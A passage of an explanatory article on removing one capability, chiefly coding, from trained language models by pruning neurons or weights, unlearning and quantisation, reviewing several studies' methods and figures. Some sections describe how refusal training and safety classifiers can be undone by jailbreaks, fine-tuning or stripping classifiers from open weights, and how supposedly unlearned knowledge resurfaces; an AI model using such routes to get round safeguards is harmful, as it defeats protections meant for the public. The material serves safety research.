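# Removing one capability from a trained language model: pruning, unlearning, quantisation and the problem of interleaved neurons

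## Neurons, weight groups and what it means to remove a capability

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. All its abilities, from writing Python to translating Chinese, depend on one set of several billion numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually. Capability removal is the attempt to take one ability out of a trained model while leaving the rest unchanged. For example, a developer might want an assistant that can still draft letters, do arithmetic and explain cell biology, but cannot turn a software flaw into a working attack.

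When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it reported that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. Opus 4.7 was weaker at cyber tasks than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but it was also weaker in general, so the gap alone is little evidence that those efforts worked. Anthropic deliberately avoided training Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cyber tasks. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model still improved substantially at them because it became more capable overall. It came close to Anthropic's strongest cyber model at finding vulnerabilities but stayed far behind at exploiting them. Leaving a subject out of the training tasks does not reliably keep the ability out of the model, which is one reason to look inside the trained model for the parts responsible for it.

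### Refusing and being unable

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The safeguards on Fable 5 are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyber evaluations when blocking was switched on and nobody tried to get around it. A tester who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the model lacked an ability it plainly has as Mythos 5.

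Developers can also train a model to refuse by rewarding it for turning certain requests down. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) notes that such training from human feedback can suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it, citing jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get past a refusal) as evidence. The difference between suppressing and removing knowledge matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) observes that fine-tuning, a short further round of training, can often undo such protections cheaply, and that anyone with the weights can often remove the classifiers too.

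A model that is unable to do a task fails however the user phrases the request, because its weights no longer support the computation. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks degrees of inability. At the lowest level, behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the unwanted material under ordinary prompts, but the knowledge may persist in the weights. Above that, the knowledge is weaker in the model's internal representations but not gone. At the highest level, true forgetting, the model behaves like one that never trained on the material. The survey places most methods that retrain the weights at the lowest level.

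Researchers also disagree about terminology. *Position* (2026) argues that the field overuses the term "machine unlearning" and would reserve it for methods whose result matches retraining from scratch without the offending data. The paper accepts that if those data also taught the model something useful, a properly unlearned model must lose that too. A method that preserves the useful part may be worth having, but under this definition it counts as suppression or editing. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) instead uses "untraining" for erasing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for erasing the whole behaviour those examples illustrate. Capability removal is unlearning in this broader sense. For example, removing a model's ability to write programs means using a sample of programs to represent the rest, because nobody can list every program the model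 might write.

### What a neuron is

Nearly all large language models are transformers: stacks of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and each block adds something to it. Attention blocks carry information from one token to another. Feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time, and compute

```
output = W_down (act(W_gate x) * (W_up x))
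```

Here x is the incoming vector of d numbers. W_gate and W_up are weight matrices with n rows and d columns, so each turns x into a list of n numbers. The asterisk means entry-by-entry multiplication, and W_down, with d rows and n columns, turns the product back into a vector of d numbers. The function act is usually SiLU, z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) gives the block in this form. The design is called SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted gated design, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples.

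The same formula, written out entry by entry, is a sum:

```
h_j = act(gate_j · x) × (up_j · x)
output = h_1 down_1 + h_2 down_2 + ... + h_n down_n
```

where gate_j is row j of W_gate, up_j is row j of W_up, and down_j is column j of W_down. A neuron is one term of this sum. It consists of one row of W_gate, one row of W_up and one column of W_down, and the number h_j is its activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the division of labour: the two rows determine which contents of x set the neuron off, and the column is what the neuron then adds to the token's vector. Since h_j can be negative, the same neuron may add its column in one context and subtract it in another.

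Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, has about seven billion weights. Its feed-forward matrices measure 14,336 by 4,096, according to *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), so each layer has 14,336 neurons. Each neuron has 4,096 weights in each of three matrices, or 12,288 in total. The model's 32 layers therefore contain 458,752 neurons, with about 5.6 billion weights, most of the model's total.

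Deleting neuron j by setting h_j to zero removes its term from the sum and leaves the other terms in that block unchanged. Later layers then receive a slightly different vector, which is how damage spreads. Erasing the neuron's weights has the same effect. The pruning method in *LILA* (2026) does this by removing the same row of W_gate and W_up and the matching column of W_down. *Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization* (2026) also treats these three slices as one coupled group, which is removed or kept as a whole.

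### Measuring what a deletion does

An experimenter who wants to remove a model's coding ability first needs two collections of text. The forget data are examples of the ability to remove, and the retain data are examples of what the model should keep. Pochinkov and Schoots used program code from GitHub as the forget data and the Pile, a large general collection of text, as the retain data. About a tenth of the Pile is code, so they filtered out the text with a GitHub label. Otherwise, the retain data would have included examples of the ability they wanted to remove.

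Ablation means setting part of a model to zero to see what the model loses. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) zero the activations of chosen neurons at the input to W_down while the model runs, without changing the weights. Pochinkov and Schoots instead set a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to zero. Both methods have the same effect on the neuron, but only changing the weights produces a model that someone could release.

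Any ablation does some harm, so if a model codes worse after losing 5,000 neurons, we need a matched control to show how it would have done after losing 5,000 others. Armstrong and colleagues switch off the selected neurons, then switch off the same number of random ones, and count only the difference as damage. If the selected set raises the model's error by 2.0 and the random set raises it by 0.3, the net damage is 1.7. They also exclude the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity from both sets, because removing those hurts the model at everything. The control is limited because they drew the random set only once per experiment, with a fixed seed, so we can't tell how much the results vary from one random set to another.

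This error is usually the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has an NLL of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a model that gives it one tenth has an NLL of 2.30. Perplexity is the exponential of NLL, so these models have perplexities of 2 and 10, and each additional nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. Both measure how well a model predicts text, which is not quite the same as whether it can finish a task, so experimenters often add a test with right and wrong answers.

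### Deleting, retraining and rounding

Pruning, unlearning and quantisation change the weights of a trained model in different ways. Pruning deletes parts of the model. Unlearning, in most papers, means further training that lowers performance on the forget data while maintaining it on the retain data. This can change many weights slightly without removing any. Quantisation lowers precision by replacing each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values.

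Quantisation exists to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, by the reckoning of Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *OneComp*. They give the standard recipe for a set of weights that share one grid of values. With b bits there are 2^b levels, evenly spaced, and the step between them, which they call the scale, is

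```
step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)
```

If a group's weights run from −0.30 to 0.45, 4-bit quantisation gives 16 levels with a step of 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.12 rounds to the nearest level, 0.10. The rounding error is 0.02, which is less than half a step, the maximum for any weight inside the range. The file stores the weight as a whole number from 0 to 15, and a second whole number, the zero point, records which level stands for zero. At 2 bits the same group has only four levels and a step of 0.25, so 0.12 rounds to 0, which has the same effect as deleting the weight.

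This is why precision can be used to control capabilities as well as memory use. In *Task-Circuit Quantization*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025) identify the weights that matter most to a chosen task, keep those at 16 bits and round the rest. They do this to preserve an ability, but a developer who wanted to remove it could instead round those weights most coarsely.

Weights share a scale because each scale also takes up storage. A 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit to each, whereas a separate 16-bit scale for every 4-bit weight would take four times the space of the weight itself. A separate scale would also make the number of bits irrelevant, since *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) points out that in a group of one the scale already reproduces the weight exactly. A single scale for a whole matrix, however, has to cover its largest weights, which makes rounding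 coarser. Adding one weight of 2.70 to the example group increases the step from 0.05 to 0.20, so 0.12 is rounded to 0.20. *StreamDQ* (2026) attributes the popularity of small groups to this trade-off between accuracy and overhead. According to Ichikawa and colleagues, the usual arrangement splits each row of a matrix into groups of 128 consecutive weights.

Each row of W_gate or W_up belongs to a single neuron, and so does any group of weights within it. A row of W_down crosses all the neurons in the layer, so a group of 128 holds one weight from each of 128 different neurons, and all these weights get the same precision. Armstrong and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried and failed to use such groups to treat language-selective neurons differently from the rest.

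### Where to cut, and how to judge the result

An experimenter can act on units other than groups of weights. The largest is the layer. Deleting one from Mistral-7B removes 14,336 neurons and an attention block. Each attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and each weight the earlier tokens differently. Neurons, groups of weights and single weights are progressively smaller units.

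A direction is a fixed mixture of many activations, so it is not stored in any one place in the file. An edit can subtract that mixture while leaving every neuron in place. Researchers have long disagreed about whether abilities line up with neurons or with directions. Gerstner and Schütze report that some researchers hold that a network's meaningful features are overlapping directions, each spread over a number of neurons, while others allow that a feature may sometimes be a single neuron. The answer determines how cleanly an ability can be removed. If coding is a mixture to which a thousand neurons contribute, and those neurons also contribute to other mixtures, deleting them will remove parts of other abilities too.

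Every removal raises three questions: whether the model lost the intended capability, what else it lost, and whether the loss lasted. A method can do well on one and poorly on another. The AI Security Institute tested one safeguard for open-weight protein models, filtering dangerous material out of the data before training, and judged it effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with suppression of a subject during the model's initial training. The resulting models were substantially harder to retrain in that subject than models with filtering alone or with unlearning applied afterwards, with limited loss of other abilities.

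Durability is the easiest of the three to overestimate, because a test straight after the removal cannot measure it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that standard tests can suggest a model has forgotten something when reworded questions and strategic prompts can still draw it out. In some cases, unlearned knowledge has come back without an adversary, after routine rounding of the weights to 4 bits.

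## Pruning coding ability: attention heads, neurons and single weights

Coding is a convenient ability to practise removing because public code is plentiful, a computer can check whether a program works, and a model that can no longer program endangers nobody. Pochinkov and Schoots chose it for similar reasons in 2024. They measured how active each neuron was on code and on other text, then deleted the neurons that were mostly active on code. In November 2026 another group removed the same ability from newer models by zeroing single weights. Together, the two experiments removed components ranging in size from whole attention heads to single weights.

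### Ranking neurons by a ratio

Pochinkov and Schoots worked mainly with older open-weight models, among them Meta's OPT, which they tested at sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion weights. OPT's feed-forward neurons have no gate. Each has one row of incoming weights, and its activation z is zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. They reasoned that zero is a neuron's default state, and that a neuron matters for a text to the extent that its activation departs from zero. This gave them four measures of importance, each computed over a sample of text:

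```
freq = share of tokens on which z is above zero
abs  = mean of |z|
rms  = square root of the mean of z²
std  = standard deviation of z
```

The standard deviation is there because a neuron that always has the same value carries no information. The mean absolute activation gave the most reliable results, so they used it for most of their experiments. A neuron's score is then a ratio:

```
score = importance on forget data / (importance on retain data + ε)
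```

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with a mean absolute activation of 0.9 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 9. One with 3.0 on code and 2.0 on general text scores 1.5, so it stays in the model for longer, even though it is the more active of the two on code.

Pochinkov and Schoots recorded activations on samples of 100,000 next-token predictions, scored every feed-forward neuron, deleted the top 2%, tested the model, and then repeated the process on the pruned model. After 50 rounds no feed-forward neurons remained. They recomputed the scores each round because earlier research had found that when part of a model is removed, another part can take over its task. In OPT-1.3B, ranking all the neurons only once worked about as well in the early rounds. In later rounds the single ranking gave odd results, with accuracy on code sometimes rising as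 more neurons were deleted.

Testing after each round of pruning shows how much performance the model has lost on code and on general text, so a developer could choose when to stop. In OPT-6.7B, accuracy on general text had fallen by 5% when accuracy on code was down about 35%, and by 20% when accuracy on code was down about 80%. Perplexity rose 64-fold on code (4.2 nats) while it doubled on general text (0.7 nats). The pruning was clearly selective, but doubling perplexity on general text is a serious loss in a model that people are still meant to use.

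Accuracy here means how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. Low accuracy on code could mean that the model no longer understands programming, or only that it fails to continue text laid out like code. Pochinkov and Schoots did not determine which had happened.

### Heads, attention neurons and feed-forward neurons

The same loop works on attention blocks. Each head produces a short vector for every token, and the model multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the token's main vector. Pochinkov and Schoots treated each number in the short vector as an attention neuron. For each kind of unit, they found the pruning round where the loss on code exceeded the loss on general text by the most. In OPT-1.3B this gap was 59.6 points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons.

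They also tried deleting whole heads, scoring each head by the mean or median importance of its neurons. This comparison ran for only 20 rounds and used a different measure of accuracy, which excludes the 50 most common tokens and counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten guesses, so its figures can't be compared with the previous ones. The largest gaps in OPT-1.3B were 65.6 points for feed-forward neurons, 37.6 for attention neurons and 15.1 for heads. Since heads consist of attention neurons, the fall from 37.6 to 15.1 was an early sign that coarser units are less selective. A head that helps with code also contains neurons that help with other things, and deleting the head removes them all.

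The advantage of feed-forward neurons over attention neurons was less general. It also appeared in Galactica (52.4 points against 41.7) and RoBERTa (58.3 against 41.5), but in Pythia the two were nearly equal (46.2 and 46.6). Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that dropout explained the difference. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, and Pythia's developers did not use it. They had expected dropout to spread each ability over more neurons, making it harder to remove, but they found the reverse. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because Pythia differs from the other models in more than dropout and the study did not include the same model trained with and without it.

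When Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove Python ability while keeping other programming languages, they separated the two less well than they had separated code from general text.

One of their side experiments showed a danger in choosing which neurons to delete by their activity. They were pruning Llama 2 7B to make it less toxic, removing half a percent of the neurons at a time. After two rounds, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell to 0% and its perplexity rose above 100,000. This didn't happen when they pruned only attention neurons. They suspected that the pruning had removed a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations that the rest of the model depended on. Armstrong and colleagues later left the most active 0.1% of neurons alone, which guards against this.

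The gated neurons in more recent models are selective too. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied four Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had specialised for code or mathematics. They measured selectivity as the difference between a neuron's average activation on the target task and on other tasks, divided by the neuron's standard deviation, rather than as a ratio. Deleting the most selective 5% of feed-forward neurons brought the models close to failure at their speciality, and deleting about 10% reduced their accuracy on it to zero. Their answers to reading questions and everyday conversation changed fairly little.

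This is weaker evidence of clean removal than it may seem. The collapsed models often produced meaningless or endlessly repeating text, which is a more general failure than being unable to program. For reading and conversation, Siam and colleagues measured how similar the answers were to the original model's, not whether they were correct. They also left mathematics out of the comparison tasks for the coding models, because earlier work suggested that coding and mathematics share structure. In the experiments on single weights, harm to mathematics was the main side effect.

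### Scoring single weights

A feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights, and some of them may matter for code while others do not. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Coding Spot*, scored each weight separately. The score estimates how much the model's error would change if that one weight became zero:

```
change in error ≈ −weight × gradient
importance      = |weight × gradient|
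```

The gradient is the slope of the error with respect to the weight. Removing a weight of 0.04 with a gradient of −0.5 would raise the error by about 0.02 nats. Standard training software computes the gradients of all weights at once, so billions of weights can be ranked without deleting each one in turn. But the estimate is a straight-line approximation for a single weight, and it is a poor guide to the effect of removing millions together.

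Kim and colleagues computed the scores on code in ten programming languages, added them up and deleted the highest-ranking weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the top 0.09% reduced the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests, from 97.56 to 0. But the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, also fell, from 76.72 to 0.61. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible of four continuations of a passage, it fell from 59.10 to 26.82, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. Even zeroing 0.0025% of the weights, or about 200,000, reduced the GSM8K score to 2.35. The model needs the highest-ranking weights for nearly everything, not just code. The abstract of the published version, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), describes non-coding functions as largely preserved, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

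Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, had already encountered this problem with mathematics and found a remedy. They ranked each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its inputs, which requires no gradients. They listed the top weights for mathematics and for a general language task, then deleted only those found solely on the mathematics list. Deleting the whole mathematics list destroyed reading comprehension and general knowledge as well as mathematics. When they deleted only the weights unique to that list, mathematics still collapsed, but the other abilities fell about as much as they did when the same number of random weights were deleted. In Llama-3.2-1B, the weights unique to the mathematics list made up between 1.5% and 1.8% of the model's weights and were spread fairly evenly over its layers.

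Christ and colleagues also tried an existing method that selects whole neurons by how often they are active, and it worked well in some models and badly in others. This is some evidence for deleting single weights rather than whole neurons, but the two methods also use different scoring.

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, combined the gradient score with the subtraction:

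```
region = (top k% of weights for code) minus (top k% for general text)
```

They used the same ten programming languages for code and Wikipedia articles in six human languages for general text. The percentage k is the cut-off for both rankings, so the region is smaller than k% of the weights. With k at 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, it contains about 23.7 million weights, or roughly 0.34% of those in the model's layers. About a third of the top weights for code were therefore also top weights for general text, and stayed in the model. The region has as many weights as some 1,900 neurons, but the ranking selects weights individually, from both attention and feed-forward blocks.

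Kum and colleagues also used a stricter control than a random draw. For each region, they chose weights outside it, matching the number from each matrix and the distribution of sizes. Matching sizes matters because large weights tend to score high under any formula that multiplies by the weight, and deleting them does more harm than deleting small ones.

With k at 0.5%, the scores were as follows. Higher is better except for perplexity, which they measured on Wikipedia text.

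| Model | Deleted weights | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| | coding region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| | matched control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| | coding region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
| | matched control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
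| | coding region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
| | matched control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

All three models could no longer solve any HumanEval problems, while the controls lowered their scores by between 2 and 6 points. HumanEval consists of Python problems, and Kum and colleagues had left Python out of the code they used to find the region. The weights that matter for ten other languages must therefore matter for Python too, which fits Pochinkov and Schoots's difficulty in removing Python alone. A developer who tried to remove one programming language would probably damage the others.

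A score of zero shows that the models could no longer write working programs, but not why. One systematic fault, such as broken indentation, is enough to make a model fail every test in the set.

### The cost to mathematics

Removing Llama-3.1-8B's coding ability also did heavy damage to its other abilities. Its GSM8K score fell by 63.5 points, from 81.5 to 18.0, while the matched control lowered it by only 7. HellaSwag fell by about 10 points, compared with less than one for the control. Perplexity rose from 8.29 to 15.25, an increase of 0.61 nats, compared with 0.13 nats for the control. The model was no longer good at arithmetic word problems, but it could still produce and judge ordinary English. It also did much better than the model Kim and colleagues had pruned without the subtraction.

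Nearly half of the damage to mathematics came at the end, when little coding ability was left. With k at 0.25%, HumanEval had fallen to 3.7 while GSM8K was still at 47.5. Raising k to 0.5% removed the last 3.7 points on HumanEval and another 29.5 on GSM8K. A developer who could accept a model that solves one programming problem in 27 could stop at 0.25% and keep much more of its mathematics.

In the other two models, deleting the region lowered the GSM8K score by only 7 or 8 points more than deleting the control did. Mistral-7B fell from 54.0 to 32.0 with the region deleted and to 39.0 with the control deleted, so most of the loss came from deleting that many weights of that size anywhere. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 68.5 to 55.5 with the region deleted and to 63.5 with the control deleted. Every figure comes from a single run, so we can't tell how much of a 7-point gap is noise. Mistral's control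 score rose from 43.5 at the smallest cut-off to 52.0 at the next, then fell to 39.0 at the one after, although each step deleted more weights.

GSM8K nevertheless declined in every reference model that Kum and colleagues tested, and they call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that switching off code-selective neurons lowered three models' GSM8K scores by 16 to 24 points, net of a random control. A likely explanation comes from *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which traced how language models do arithmetic written as symbols, as word problems and as code. All three forms relied on a compact set of shared neurons, and restoring those neurons' activations corrected most wrong answers. If a model uses the same neurons for arithmetic in code and in word problems, removing the first ability will damage the second.

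The choice of retain data made this worse. Subtracting the top weights for Wikipedia protects the abilities that Wikipedia text uses, and encyclopedia articles contain few calculations. The next step would be to subtract the top weights for mathematics as well, which Kum and colleagues did not try. That might preserve the GSM8K score, or it might leave so many of the shared weights in place that the model could still program. Christ and colleagues removed mathematics but did not test whether this also damaged coding.

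### Whether the region survives compression

Developers often round, prune or fine-tune a model's weights before releasing it. If a list of 23.7 million positions stopped working after every such change, somebody would have to repeat the search for each version. Kum and colleagues tested whether the list still works on 21 pairs of models, applying seven methods to each of their three models. Three methods round weights to 4 bits (plain rounding, GPTQ and AWQ), and three delete 30% of the weights (by size alone, Wanda and SparseGPT). The seventh is LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute than full fine-tuning. It keeps the original weights frozen and trains small additional matrices, which can then be merged into them.

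For the 18 compressed models, the researchers found the coding region in the released model, compressed that model, and zeroed the same positions in the compressed copy. For the three LoRA pairs, they found the region in a copy with all its weights fine-tuned, then zeroed it in a second copy fine-tuned with LoRA on the same 500 examples. These pairs show that a region can carry over between two fine-tuned copies of the same model, but not that a region from the released model still works in a fine-tuned copy.

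Zeroing the old positions took HumanEval scores to zero or close to it in all 21 pairs. The effect was weakest in the LoRA version of Mistral-7B, which kept just under a tenth of its score. With matched controls, the models kept between 61% and 115% of their scores, and a few improved slightly. Pruning had already zeroed at most 3.4% of the positions in any region, so it could not have done the damage in advance.

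Kum and colleagues then searched for the region again in each changed model and recovered only 22% to 73% of the original positions, with a median of about 60%. Repeating the search on an unchanged model with different samples of text recovered at least 92.7% on average, so compression and fine-tuning had changed which weights scored highest. Deleting the new regions still worked about as well as deleting the old ones. HumanEval scores fell to zero in 15 of the 21 pairs and to 3 points or less in five more.

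Removing the weights on either list can therefore disable coding in the same model, even though the two lists share less than a quarter of their entries. This makes it hard to see either list as where the ability is stored. It seems more likely that programming depends on many more weights than the cut-off includes, and that a model fails once it loses enough of the important ones. Finding a set of weights whose removal breaks an ability is easier than finding all the weights that support it.

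Kum and colleagues split the positions into three sets to see which did the most damage when deleted: those on both lists, those only on the old one and those only on the new one. Deleting the shared set hurt coding most in 20 of the 21 pairs, even in most of the cases where it was the smallest. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B after pruning by size, where deleting the shared set did the least harm. In Llama-3.2-3B after GPTQ rounding, deleting the 4.2 million shared weights lowered the HumanEval score from 48.8 to 0.6, whereas deleting the 6.1 million that appeared only on the old list lowered it to 18.9. Deleting the shared set reduced the score to zero in only four pairs. This part of the study had no matched controls, so some of the damage from each set may come from deleting millions of weights, regardless of which ones they were.

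A developer can still target a region found in the full-precision model after 4-bit rounding or moderate pruning. To check that the region still works, the developer has to delete its weights and test the model. Searching again and comparing the two lists is a poor check, because the overlap did not predict how well the old region worked. It is unknown how far these results extend, because the models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, each method ran at only one strength, and each condition ran once. Rounding to 2 bits or deleting 60% of the weights might move the important positions much further.

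These tests showed that the target persisted after rounding, pruning or fine-tuning. They did not show whether the removal would persist, because the deletion came last in every pair and no model had a chance to relearn what it had lost. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test relearning either, because of the cost of retraining. Siam and colleagues did fine-tune their pruned models. A 7-billion-weight coding model that had lost 35% of its neurons recovered from 43.3 to 68.3 on HumanEval after LoRA training on about 7,000 examples, compared with 85.4 before pruning. But they had removed the neurons least selective for code, which left most of what the model uses for coding in place. They did not try the same training on the models that had lost their most selective neurons.

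## Switching off the neurons of one language, of code or of a school subject

Deleting parts of a model that serve coding always damaged something else, though by very different amounts. One possible reason is that only some abilities have neurons of their own. In August 2026 Armstrong and colleagues tested this by applying one method to eight kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese, program code, and exam questions from four groups of school and university subjects. They used three open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, which have 939,008 feed-forward neurons between them. For each of the three languages and for code, they found neurons they could switch off with very little harm to the other three, but they found no such neurons for the subject groups.

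### A neuron's share

For each kind of text, Armstrong and colleagues recorded every neuron's average absolute activation. The language samples were 96 passages of 512 tokens each. The English came from Wikipedia, the code from short Python problems, and the Spanish and Chinese from a collection of translated sentences. They then calculated each neuron's domain share, which for Chinese is

```
share = mean |activation| on Chinese /
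        (sum of the means on English, code, Spanish and Chinese)
```

Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.84 on Chinese, 0.16 on Spanish, 0.12 on English and 0.08 on code. The total is 1.20, so its share for Chinese is 0.70. A neuron that is equally active on all four has a share of 0.25 for each. Armstrong and colleagues count a neuron as strongly selective if its largest share exceeds 0.60, meaning it is more than one and a half times as active on one kind of text as on the other three combined.

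The share measures how selectively a neuron responds to one kind of text, not how much the neuron contributes. If all four activations in the example were a hundred times smaller, the share would still be 0.70, even though the neuron would contribute almost nothing. The share also depends on which kinds of text are compared. If French had been a fifth kind, a neuron equally active on French and Spanish could not have had a share above 0.50 for either.

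The masks leave out the most active 0.1% of neurons. Masking such neurons could badly damage a model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) masked just four neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13 to about 379,000, although they used a broader definition of a neuron.

The mask for each kind of text then consists of the neurons with the highest shares, up to 2% of the neurons in the model. That is about 5,000 neurons in Qwen, 4,600 in Llama and 9,200 in Mistral. Armstrong and colleagues applied each mask in turn and measured the damage to all four kinds of text, subtracting the damage done by a random mask of the same size.

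Testing each of four masks on four kinds of text gives a table of 16 numbers, called a damage matrix. The diagonal shows how much each mask harms its target, and the other 12 entries show how much it harms the other kinds of text.

### Languages and code

| Model | Neurons with a share above 0.60 | Mean damage to the target (nats) | Mean damage to the other texts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 |
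| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | +0.006 |

The negative numbers mean that the random mask did slightly more harm to the other texts than the selective masks did. This makes sense because the selective masks contain neurons that are unusually inactive on those texts. The most extreme result was for Chinese in Mistral. Compared with the random mask, masking the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 nats on English, so perplexity was about 5,300 times higher on Chinese and about 1% higher on English.

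The four masks together cover about 8% of each model's neurons, but only about 1% of neurons pass the 0.60 threshold for strong selectivity, so at least six out of seven masked neurons had only a milder preference for their target. The separation comes from thousands of neurons that have a mild preference for one kind of text, and a few that are used for almost nothing else.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the size of the masks from 0.5% to 20% of the neurons. Damage rose steeply up to 2% and levelled off by about 5%. In their introduction, they write that the 2% mask causes about 94% of the maximum damage, but in their results the average is 72%. The lower figure is more plausible as an average. The higher one is close to what they measured for Chinese in Mistral, where masking 0.5% of the neurons already caused 6.09 nats of damage and the damage levelled off at about 9. Chinese was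 unusually concentrated, however, and English had the shallowest curve in every model.

They also conclude that larger models depend more heavily on their selective neurons, because the mean damage rises from the smallest model to the largest. But the models come from three companies and differ in training data as well as size. The Chinese mask also raises Mistral's mean a lot, since the other three masks averaged only about 1.6 nats of damage.

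It is less clear what the models lost, because a model that can no longer predict Chinese text may still understand it. In all three models, the Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, where the model selects the next token, so masking them could stop the model from writing a language without stopping it from reading it. Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether the masked model could answer Chinese questions in English, which would have shown whether it could still read Chinese.

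### What masking code did to mathematics

The damage matrix covers only four kinds of text, so Armstrong and colleagues also tested the masked models on 150 GSM8K word problems. The table shows the percentage each model solved.

| Neurons masked | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
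| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Compared with the random mask, masking the code neurons lowered the score by 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points in the three models. With 150 problems, the standard error of a difference between two of these scores is about five points. Each drop is more than three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be noise.

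The exact size of the loss is less certain. Qwen solved eight more problems with random neurons masked than with none masked, probably by chance. Armstrong and colleagues measured Qwen's losses against this higher score and call the results conservative, but the higher baseline makes the losses look bigger. The code mask lowered Qwen's score by 12 points relative to the unmasked model, rather than 17.3. Armstrong and colleagues also cut off every answer after 256 tokens, which may explain why Llama-3.2-3B scored only 37.3 before any masking, when Kum and colleagues measured 68.5. Masked models could have lost some points because they wrote longer answers that were cut off, rather than because they calculated worse.

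Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons rather than the English ones. This fits the results for Qwen and Mistral, where masking the English neurons made little difference. But in Llama, masking the English neurons lowered the score by 13.3 points and masking the Chinese neurons lowered it by 10.0. Masking the code neurons still had the largest effect, but word problems in that model seem to depend on several groups of neurons.

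The choice of texts may explain part of the effect. Python problems are full of digits and operators, which are rare in encyclopedia articles and translated sentences. None of the four samples was mathematical, so a neuron that responds to numbers anywhere would have looked like a code neuron. This explanation is consistent with other evidence. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* identified shared arithmetic neurons. Keeping only those neurons in the late feed-forward blocks and replacing the rest with their average activations preserved nearly all of the model's arithmetic. Replacing only the shared neurons quickly degraded it.

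Code and mathematics can share neurons even if the model did not learn mathematics from code. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained with and without code. Including code changed the GSM8K score by 0.4% and lowered the score on MATH, a harder set of problems, by about 23%. Leaving code out of the training data might therefore harm mathematical ability less than removing the code neurons afterwards.

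### Activity and necessity

The first widely used method for finding language neurons came from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They called it language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron they measured the fraction of tokens in each language on which its gate was above zero, and divided these fractions by their sum to get p_1, p_2 and so on. They then calculated the entropy:

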